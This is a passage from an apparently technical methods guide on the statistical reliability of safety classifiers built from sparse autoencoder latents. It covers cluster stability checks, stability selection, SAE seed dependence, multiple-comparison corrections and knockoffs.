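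In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the method to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They selected the 150 features that correlated most strongly with any of the symptoms and obtained canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The conventional significance test gave p < 0.0001, but that test does not account for the feature selection.

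Dinga and colleagues then shuffled the symptoms between patients 1,999 times and repeated both the selection and the canonical correlation analysis each time. The correlations in the shuffled data were often at least as high as the original ones (p = 0.64 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second). This is expected with so many features. Even without selection, 150 random features can reproduce about 80% of the variation in any one symptom across 187 people, and canonical correlation analysis also weights the symptoms to make the correlation as high as possible. When the selection was repeated within each fold of ten-fold cross-validation, the correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

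The variance ratio and the silhouette score were both best with three clusters. To test whether data without clusters could produce values as good, they used a method similar to SigClust. They drew samples of 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real scores, clustered each sample in the same way, and recorded the best value of each measure. The values from the real data were not unusual compared with those from the samples, with p-values of 0.45 for the variance ratio and 0.19 for the silhouette score.

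They also left out one patient at a time and repeated the analysis from feature selection onwards. Removing a single patient was enough to change the weights dramatically and move other patients between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had resampled only the final scores, after feature selection and canonical correlation analysis, so their check could not detect instability in those two steps.

These results don't prove that the original biotypes were false, because the Dutch patients had a wider range of diagnoses, 18% were in remission, and the symptom questionnaire was different. Dinga and colleagues also accept that the original study contains indirect evidence of a real link between connectivity and symptoms, because patients left out of the clustering had similar symptoms to those in the clusters they were assigned to. They still argue that a continuous score would be more useful than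 biotypes, because a slight change in connectivity could move a patient across a biotype boundary and change their predicted chance of responding to treatment from 80% to 20%.

Several members of the original team replied to an early version of this critique in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They reanalysed the original 220 patients 1,000 times, each time training on 90% of them and testing on the other 10%. They confirmed that the method overfits. With 190 features, the typical correlation in held-out patients was only about 0.1, although it reached 0.56 with 20 features. A version that penalises large weights reached 0.74 with 160 features.

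This is good evidence that connectivity and symptoms were related in those patients. The figure of 0.74 is probably too high, though, because it is the best result from more than 1,000 combinations of settings, all compared on the held-out patients. Grosenick and colleagues acknowledge that estimating performance on new patients would require another test set. They attribute the Dutch result partly to more varied patients and different scan processing. When they imitated both in another 184 patients, the links between connectivity and symptoms weakened but did not disappear. Their reanalysis did not test whether the patients formed more than one group.

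The same team later studied 328 patients scanned on a single machine, including some from the original study (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024, *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*). They chose the settings in inner splits of the data and measured performance in outer ones. The first correlation was 0.91 in training patients and 0.49 in held-out patients. They again found four clusters, which were significant in a permutation test. But this test shuffled the symptoms, so it compared the real clusters with clusters built from connectivity scores that had no link to symptoms. The test did not address the alternative that Dinga and colleagues had raised, a single group of patients whose scores were linked to symptoms.

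Other teams have reached different answers. A study of 1,148 patients found two subtypes, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* starts from a small number of features chosen on theoretical grounds instead of searching through a large set. Patients with different biotypes responded differently to several treatments, but this paper too recommends caution until other researchers have tested the biotypes. There is now fairly good evidence that brain connectivity is linked to symptoms, but support for any particular number of distinct groups is still weak.

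### What to vary with activations

A stability check for a safety classifier should repeat every step that uses the data, as Dinga and colleagues' did, including any selection of latents before the clustering. These are the main things to vary:

- **Prompts.** If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, an ordinary bootstrap sample will almost certainly include every template, so a cluster that consists of one template will keep coming back. Resampling whole templates leaves out any given template about 36% of the time, which exposes such clusters.
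- **Random seeds.** It is better to run k-means from, say, 20 random starts, keep the solution with the lowest total distance, and then repeat this whole procedure with new seeds.
- **Cluster count.** Going from 20 clusters to 22 has to split or rearrange something, so the adjusted Rand index can't reach 1. The Jaccard index for each cluster is more informative, because it shows which clusters survive the change.
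- **Distance measure.** Some language models have a few activation entries that are much larger than the rest, and these can dominate ordinary distances. Rescaling the entries limits their influence. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activations, removes differences in overall length.
- **Layer.** Neighbouring layers should give similar clusters, because each layer usually makes only a modest change to the activation. Distant layers may represent different things, so disagreement between layers 5 and 25 is not a reason to reject the clusters at either one.

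For a classifier, the share of prompts whose verdict changes between repetitions matters more than any of these indices. Two clusterings may divide harmless prompts differently but flag the same unsafe ones. The adjusted Rand index can also stay high while verdicts change, if the large clusters stay intact but a small cluster of dangerous requests disappears in half of the repetitions.

Testing whether there is more than one group requires simulated activations. One option is to draw them from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, pass them through the same SAE, and repeat the clustering, including the choice of *k*. Simulating the SAE latents directly would work less well because most of their values are zero.

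Coherent examples can't replace this test. In the experiment that divided Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations into 64 clusters, a language model could tell a single-cluster set of examples from a mixed set about 97% of the time. But each single-cluster set contained the 20 examples closest to the cluster's centre, out of roughly 160,000. If we cut a continuum of requests from mild to extreme into 64 slices, the 20 most central examples of each slice would resemble each other too.

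## Checking that the selected features are repeatable

Researchers who build a risk score from 32 latents often describe what each one responds to. These descriptions are informative only if a similar analysis would select roughly the same latents again. A different sample of prompts can change which latents are selected, and retraining the SAE can change which latents exist.

### Stability selection

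Meinshausen and Bühlmann made repeatability the criterion for selection. The method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed can be wrapped around almost any way of choosing features:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on this half and record the *q* latents it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
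4. Keep each latent that was among the *q* in at least a share π of the halves, for example 90%.

If the prompts come from templates, each half should contain whole templates, as when resampling prompts to check clusters.

If *p* is the number of candidate latents and *V* is the number of latents kept by mistake, then under two assumptions

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With 16,384 latents, *q* = 100 and π = 0.9, the bound is 10,000/(0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.76, so the method would keep, on average, less than one latent unrelated to the label.

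This follows from splitting the prompts into two halves. An unrelated latent has a 100/16,384 chance of being selected in each half. The halves share no prompts, so its chance of being selected in both is the square of this, or about 1 in 27,000. A latent selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits, because each half belongs to only one split. If an event happens in 1 in 27,000 splits on average, the chance that it happens in at least 80% of them is at most 1/27,000 divided by 0.8. Multiplying by 16,384 latents gives an expected count of at most 0.76 unrelated latents selected this often.

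The bound is usually conservative. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and 16,384 random features, the feature selected most often would be in the top 100 in only about 60% of the halves, and the expected number of features that reach 90% is about 0.004. But the 90% threshold also excludes real features. A latent needs a correlation of about 0.36 with the label across the 200 prompts to reach it, so the method would miss most latents with a true correlation of 0.3. With 2,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.12 is enough.

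Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They chose six genes associated with vitamin production and shuffled the values of all the others between samples. They then used the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. When they chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes above every shuffled gene, and it ranked all six above them when the researchers also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

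Results reportedly change little for values of π between 0.6 and 0.9. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making *q* large enough to include every real feature, but doubling *q* from 100 to 200 raises the bound from 0.76 to about 3.

The bound assumes that the original selection method does no worse than random guessing. It also assumes exchangeability, which implies that all unrelated latents are equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that this second assumption is stronger than one would wish, and SAE latents can easily violate it. If a method ranks latents by the raw difference between their averages on safe and unsafe prompts, the latents that vary most will also have the largest differences by chance. Suppose the 100 selected latents always come from the same 200 highly variable latents, all unrelated to safety. Each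 is then selected in half of the samples, and the same reasoning gives a bound of 62 false selections instead of 0.76. Dividing each difference by the latent's spread, as Fang and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions. Its method always uses both halves of each split, and it limits how many rarely selected latents are kept, whether or not they are related to the label. "Rarely selected" here means rarely selected by the original method. In the example, among latents with at most a 0.6% chance of being selected in a random half, the method would keep at most 0.76 latents on average. This limit holds even with a single split. It does not cover the 200 highly variable latents, because the original method selects them often. It also does not exclude a latent that detects the odd formatting of jailbreaks,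 because that latent would be selected in nearly every half.

Stability selection uses the labels, so in cross-validation all 100 repetitions belong inside each fold.

### Measuring agreement between selected sets

A researcher may also want a single number for how much the selected sets agree. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 such measures in the literature. Some of them rise simply because the sets are larger. For example, two random choices of eight features out of ten have 6.4 in common on average. Their own index corrects for chance:

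$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{f=1}^{p} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{p}\right)}$$

For each latent *f*, write 1 for every run that selects it and 0 for every run that doesn't; $s_f^2$ is the variance of these values. The average number of latents selected per run is $\bar{k}$. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce, so the index is 1 if every run selects the same latents and about 0 if the selections are random. For two sets of *k* latents with *r* in common, it simplifies to

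$$\hat{\Phi} = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}$$

If two runs each select 32 of 16,384 latents and have 20 in common, the index is 0.62. Random sets would have only 0.06 latents in common on average, so correcting for chance hardly changes the index. If the runs choose from a shortlist of 100 latents, random sets would have about ten in common, and the same overlap of 20 gives an index of 0.45. Nogueira and colleagues adopt a scale for agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. They also provide confidence intervals, which help to tell whether one selection method is really more stable than another.

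A classifier can be stable even when the index is low. Suppose there are 32 pairs of latents, the two latents in each pair have a correlation of 0.95, and different pairs are unrelated. If a method picks one latent from each pair at random, two runs will pick the same latent in 16 pairs on average. The index is then 0.5, but if the risk score is a simple sum of the selected latents, the scores from the two runs have a correlation of 0.975. Swapping the latents in a pair barely affects predictions because both carry nearly the same information.

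Swapping is common with methods such as the lasso, because a latent that duplicates one already selected adds little to the fit. Ranking latents one at a time tends to keep both members of a pair or neither. Swapping can also cause stability selection to reject both latents in a pair. If each is selected in half of the samples, neither reaches 90%, even though the method selects one of them every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected.

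Other researchers have adjusted the agreement index itself to account for similar features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several such measures on every possible pair of sets drawn from seven features, and the results differed strongly from those of an unadjusted measure. So both kinds are worth reporting. The unadjusted index shows whether the same latents were selected again, and an adjusted one shows whether similar latents replaced them.

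### When the SAE itself changes

Retraining an SAE produces a new set of latents, whereas genes stay the same from one experiment to the next. Latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another, so we need to match latents before comparing selections. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. We can compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

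Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far higher than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

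For an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. If the latents in a 32-latent risk score were typical of the Llama SAE, only about ten would have a counterpart after retraining with a different seed.

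A convincing description of a latent is not evidence that it would reappear, because latents without a counterpart in the other SAE can also look meaningful. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.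 About 52% of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the subspace they occupied did. A subspace is all the directions that we can make by combining a given group of directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE described the unstable latents in a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to divide up the same subspace in different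 ways.

They reproduced this effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows the explanation is possible, not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2. The real subspace is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space. Any subspace of that size contains about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap would occur by chance.

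In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) examined how stability depends on the number of active latents. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each setting. A latent counted as stable if each of the other two SAEs had a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of all latents were stable. The share was 56% with 128 active latents and only 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting were never active, but even among those that were active reasonably often, only about 16% were stable. Each Pythia-70m activation has 512 numbers, so training an SAE that can use 256 latents at once does little to favor one set of latents over another.

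Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched latents respond to the same text. With 64 or 128 active latents, the activations of a stable latent and its match had a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match's activations were almost unrelated to the stable latent's. This is good evidence that the matches are real rather than arbitrary nearby directions in a shared subspace. It doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation of why some latents fail to reappear.

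The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable. A latent that reappears in three-quarters of SAEs would count as stable in Lim and colleagues' three-seed test 56% of the time, but almost never in Gerasimov and colleagues' test. Both teams, like Paulo and Belrose, trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match, so varying the text as well as the seed might lower the percentages.

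Repeatability also depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, but with 16,384 latents and a different training setup. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and under 2% were shared by a stricter rule like Paulo and Belrose's. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the strict figure to about 35% of the active latents. But in the setting with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents in use, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

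### Can a classifier be stable if its features are not?

Seed dependence is a serious problem for explanations. If a researcher says that a language model represents dangerous requests through 32 particular concepts, but an SAE trained with a different seed gives a different list, the first list describes one SAE as much as the model.

Two classifiers with no latents in common can still give nearly the same results. Suppose danger corresponds to a single direction in a plane. One SAE has a latent pointing exactly that way, while another has two latents at 50 degrees on either side of it. Neither of the two matches the first SAE's latent, because each has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 to it. But their sum points in the direction of danger, because their sideways parts cancel. In practice the match isn't perfect, because SAEs set many values to zero and a selection method might keep only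 one of the two latents.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this possibility. The paper compares SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. For one common type of SAE, only 2% of the latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Yet with 80 active latents per token, the best single latent recognised a concept with 73% accuracy for the smaller training set and 77% for the larger one. The reconstructions also preserved the language model's predictions almost equally well.

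Two classifiers with similar accuracies of 73% and 77% could still disagree on as many as half of the prompts if they never misclassified the same one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little, but they measured average effects on ordinary text. A latent that responds only to requests about nerve agents would hardly affect that average, but a safety classifier might depend on it. None of these studies tested whether a safety classifier flags the same prompts after its SAE is retrained.

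### Comparing selections, subspaces and predictions

To test whether the selected features are repeatable, a researcher could train five SAEs with different seeds, and preferably on different text, then repeat the selection with each one on the same prompts. Repeating the selection with a single SAE on different prompts shows how much of the variation comes from the prompts.

To check whether the explanation is repeatable, the researcher matches latents between the two SAEs and compares the selected sets. Suppose 20 of the 32 latents selected in SAE A have a counterpart in SAE B, and the method selects 15 of those counterparts. The 12 latents without a counterpart result from retraining the SAE, while the other five have counterparts that the method did not select. Checking that matched latents are active on the same prompts, as Lim and colleagues did, guards against accidental matches.

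If few latents match, the selected sets may still cover the same subspace. We can measure this by the share of A's directions that lies in the subspace of B's selected latents:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert P_B\, a_i \rVert^2$$

Here *k* is the number of latents selected in A, $a_i$ is the decoder direction of the *i*-th one, scaled to length 1, and $P_B$ keeps only the part of a direction that lies in B's subspace. In the example with two latents at 50 degrees, the overlap is 1 although no latents match. For 32 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 32/4,096, or 0.8%. Real latents aren't spread evenly, so a better baseline is the overlap between latents chosen at random from each SAE among those active about as often as the selected ones. A high overlap relative to this baseline supports interpreting the selected latents as a group, but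 not individually.

The most direct test of the classifier is to compare verdicts on held-out prompts, with each threshold set to give the same false-positive rate. Overall agreement can be misleading, because two classifiers that each flag 1% of prompts will agree on at least 98% of all prompts even if they never flag the same prompt. It is better to compare the two sets of flagged prompts by their Jaccard index, as with clusters, and to do this separately for safe and unsafe prompts.

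If the verdicts agree but the latents don't, the classifier can still be useful, but descriptions of its individual latents shouldn't be presented as facts about the language model. A classifier in use keeps the same SAE, so the disagreement becomes a practical problem only when an update to the language model requires a new SAE.

A researcher could also select only from latents that are likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues predicted which latents were stable from six measurements of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.87, although they needed several SAEs to train the predictor. Filtering latents this way could make the explanation more repeatable, but it might also exclude latents that detect rare and dangerous requests. Before adopting such a filter, the researcher should check whether it makes the classifier miss more unsafe prompts, especially in the rarest categories.

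## Correcting for many comparisons

At p < 0.05, about 819 of 16,384 unrelated latents pass by chance. Corrections for multiple comparisons lower the cut-off to allow for the number of tests, so the researcher first has to decide which tests to count.

### Which tests to count

In statistics, a family is the set of tests that a correction covers. It should include every test whose result could have ended up in the paper, even if that result was not significant.

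The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents at one layer, this gives a cut-off of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and at most a 5% chance of any false finding. If a researcher searches all 32 layers with this cut-off and reports only the layer with the best result, the search includes 524,288 tests, and about 1.6 unrelated latents will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 80%.

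Trying several cluster counts also increases the number of tests. A researcher who tries every number of clusters from 4 to 12 and tests each cluster for an unusual share of unsafe prompts has run 72 tests. If the researcher reports the version with eight clusters and corrects for only eight tests, the correction leaves out the other 64.

Abandoned attempts are harder to count because they rarely appear in a paper. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the choice of analysis settings can affect a conclusion. He used 15,840 combinations of settings from published software to search for the parts of GPT-2 small that let it complete a sentence with the right person's name. Of these, 7,561 produced a conclusion, and two conclusions picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common conclusion (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next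 (28%) to late layers. Someone who tried a few settings and reported only the most convincing result could have argued for either conclusion.

One legitimate way to make the family smaller is to select latents without using the labels. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The paper first picks the latents that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. A significance test on the remaining latents would have to correct for every latent compared in the first step. If GPT-4o had instead rated all the latents beforehand, without information about which answers were preferred, the family would contain only those with the top rating.

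### Three corrections on one list

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a family of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. With an FDR of 10%, a researcher who selects 100 latents should expect about ten to be false. With a family-wise error rate of 10%, there would be a 90% chance that all 100 are real.

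Suppose we test ten latents and get the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.021, 0.023, 0.040, 0.12, 0.35, 0.58 and 0.91. Without correction, six are significant at the 0.05 level. The table shows the cut-offs that three common corrections apply to those six.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
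| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| **Latents kept** | | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same rate but divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses remaining: ten for the smallest p-value, nine for the next, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. If *m*₀ of the hypotheses are true nulls, at least *m*₀ hypotheses remain when Holm's method reaches the first of them, so it can reject a true null only if one of their p-values is at or below 0.05/*m*₀. The chance of that is at most 5%. Holm's method never keeps fewer latents than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

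The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the FDR. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the Bonferroni cut-off by each rank, and finds the last p-value at or below its own cut-off. It keeps the latent with that p-value and all those ranked before it. Here the last such p-value is the fifth, so the method also keeps the fourth latent, although its p-value of 0.021 is above its cut-off of 0.020. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains the rule as an estimate of the share of false findings. With a cut-off of 0.023, we expect at most 10 × 0.023 = 0.23 false findings. Five latents pass, so the estimated share is 0.23/5, or 4.6%, which is below 5%.

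The difference between the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds grows with the number of real effects. With 16,384 latents and 200 prompts, a latent needs a correlation of about 0.32 with the label to pass Bonferroni. If 100 latents pass Benjamini–Hochberg, the weakest of them needs a correlation of only about 0.25.

### When latents are correlated

Latents that respond to related words tend to be correlated. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid under any correlation, but they become stricter than necessary. For example, testing two identical latents carries no more risk of a false positive than testing one, but both methods still lower the significance threshold.

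The Benjamini–Hochberg method is proven to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Latents may not meet this condition. For example, if an SAE keeps only the few largest latents, one latent can be active because another is not. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method works under any dependence, but for 16,384 tests its cut-offs are about a tenth of Benjamini–Hochberg's. On the list of ten p-values, it keeps only one latent.

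Even when the guarantee holds, the results can be misleading. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to simulated data and to biological data with shuffled labels, so that every finding was false. The method found nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, as guaranteed, but in the rest it sometimes selected as many as 20% of the features. In data on about 65 metabolites, it sometimes selected about 85%.

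Suppose 1,000 of our 16,384 latents are near-copies of each other, and none is related to safety. If their shared p-value falls below 1,000 × 0.05/16,384, or 0.003, all of them pass together. This happens in only 0.3% of datasets, but when it does, the researcher has 1,000 false findings. A long list of significant latents therefore doesn't prove that any are real. Kanduri and colleagues recommend checking whether the selected features are strongly correlated and how often shuffled labels produce a list of similar length. They also suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli method as a compromise, since it makes such batches of false findings rarer and smaller, though it also misses more real effects.

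Shuffling can also set the cut-off itself, through the maximum-statistic method:

1. Calculate each latent's correlation with the label.
2. Shuffle the labels, recalculate all the correlations, and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep the latents whose real correlation is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

This permutation test controls the family-wise error rate and accounts for correlations between latents, because shuffling the labels leaves the latents unchanged. If the 16,384 latents consist of 164 groups of near-copies, there are effectively 164 tests. With 200 prompts, the test's cut-off then falls from a correlation of about 0.32 to about 0.25, while Bonferroni's stays at 0.32. If every prompt from a template has the same label, the shuffle should reassign labels to whole templates, because shuffling the labels of single prompts would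 make the chance correlations too small.

### Testing thousands of concepts in text

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a similar method for social scientists who want to find patterns in text without choosing the concepts beforehand. Carlson runs each text through a language model and an SAE, records which latents were active anywhere in it, and tests every latent. To set the cut-off, he gives each text a random weight instead of shuffling labels. He can also record the *k*-th largest statistic instead of the largest, which limits the chance of *k* or more false findings to 5%.

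In one application, 1,033 people in two randomly assigned groups explained why someone else joined a political campaign. Carlson tested 12,005 latents from Gemma 2 2B for a difference between the groups. With *k* = 1, the ordinary family-wise error rate, he found two latents that differed. With *k* = 5 he found 11, but the guarantee then allows up to four of them to be false. Several of the 11 also respond to nearly the same thing, mentions of an article, so they are not 11 separate discoveries.

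His other application used 503 answers to a question about the causes of inflation. He dropped the latents that were never active in the answers and those most often active in general text, which left 3,915. He then tested whether each one's probability of being active was zero, and reports 818 discoveries. But a latent that is active in even one answer can't have a probability of zero, so all 3,915 null hypotheses were false before he ran the test. The confidence intervals are more informative. For example, the interval for the share of answers that activate a latent for inflation or rising prices is 39% to 55%, adjusted for examining many latents at once.

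Carlson argues that his method leaves little room for cherry-picking because it tests the whole SAE. The researcher still chooses the language model, the layer, the SAE and any filter, and Carlson recommends registering these choices in advance.

### Knockoffs

The tests so far consider one latent at a time, so a latent can pass just because it is correlated with another that matters. Knockoffs test whether a latent tells us anything about the label that the other latents do not. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent, made without using the labels. The method works as follows:

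1. Generate a knockoff for every latent, such that swapping any latents with their knockoffs would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Train one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the latent's own weight. Call the difference *W*.
4. Keep the latents with *W* of at least τ, where τ is the smallest value of *t* for which

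$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here *q* is the target FDR. A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many useless latents have strongly positive ones. If 40 latents have *W* of at least 0.2 and three have −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false findings is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. Because of the added 1, a search with *q* = 0.1 selects either at least ten latents or none.

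### The sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select SAE latents that separate positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. He started with the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences and selected 129 at a target FDR of 0.1. If the guarantee holds, about 13 or fewer of these should be false selections on average. He concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

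The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with approximately the same covariance as the latents. Unlike SAE latents, Gaussian knockoffs can be negative and are almost never zero. The latent with the third-highest *W*, for example, was active on only 5% of the sentences. Because of this mismatch, useless latents may not have an even chance of a positive *W*, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%. Researchers could estimate the effect by generating labels that depend on 50 known latents, running the procedure, and counting how many other latents it selects. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites several generators for non-Gaussian knockoffs.

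Enkhbayar cut 32,768 latents to 512 without using the labels, so the cut doesn't invalidate the test. But the results apply only to those 512, and the cut favours latents that are active often or strongly over rare ones. A latent may be selected because it correlates with one of the 32,256 left out, since the test accounts only for the other 511 that were kept.

Enkhbayar reports 77.4% accuracy, but only on the training sentences. It is also unclear whether the classifier used only the selected latents, according to a figure caption, or all 512 latents and their knockoffs, according to the text. The second option gives 1,024 inputs, and ordinary linear regression on that many columns of random numbers would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences. His classifier penalises large weights, which reduces this effect, but the 50% he uses for comparison is still too low.

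He also reports that the average *W* of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rejected ones, and treats this as evidence of real signal. The comparison is circular because he selected the latents for having a high *W*. If we drew 512 values of *W* from a bell curve centred on zero and took the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2, and he describes ratios of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) handles a similar situation better. It selects the 150 highest-scoring features in each experiment, does not count their high scores as a result, and tests the features on separate data.

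The rejected latents aren't necessarily noise either, because controlling the FDR limits false selections but not missed ones. Two near-duplicate latents can both get a low *W*, just as stability selection can reject both. Such pairs also weaken the test for every other latent, because Enkhbayar's construction makes all the knockoffs more like the originals when any latents are nearly redundant.

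Enkhbayar appears to have missed some useful latents. In his data, *W* was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If useless latents are equally likely to fall on either side, at most about 360 are useless, so at least about 150 are useful, and he selected only 129. He describes the latents with the most negative *W* as misleading, but useless latents should produce negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to set the threshold.

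### Searching in several rounds

Suppose a researcher runs 100 rounds of feature search and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% in each. In 99 rounds there is nothing to find, and in the other the method finds one real latent. About five of the 99 empty rounds will produce a false finding. If each of the five produces only one, five of the six reported latents are false, or 83%, although the researcher controlled the FDR at 5% in every round. The FDR averages over all rounds, including those with no findings, but those rounds add nothing to the final list.

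*The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations of 3,000 hypotheses tested in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. When the Benjamini–Hochberg method was applied to each batch at 5%, the overall false discovery rate could be much higher than 5%.

If the rounds also reuse the same prompts, the later tests are circular, and correcting for the number of rounds alone cannot fix this.

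The simplest solution is to treat all the rounds as exploration and test the final candidates once on fresh prompts. The correction then has to cover only those candidates, however many rounds it took to find them. For 40 candidates and 200 fresh prompts, Bonferroni's method requires a correlation of about 0.23, compared with 0.32 for all 16,384 latents.

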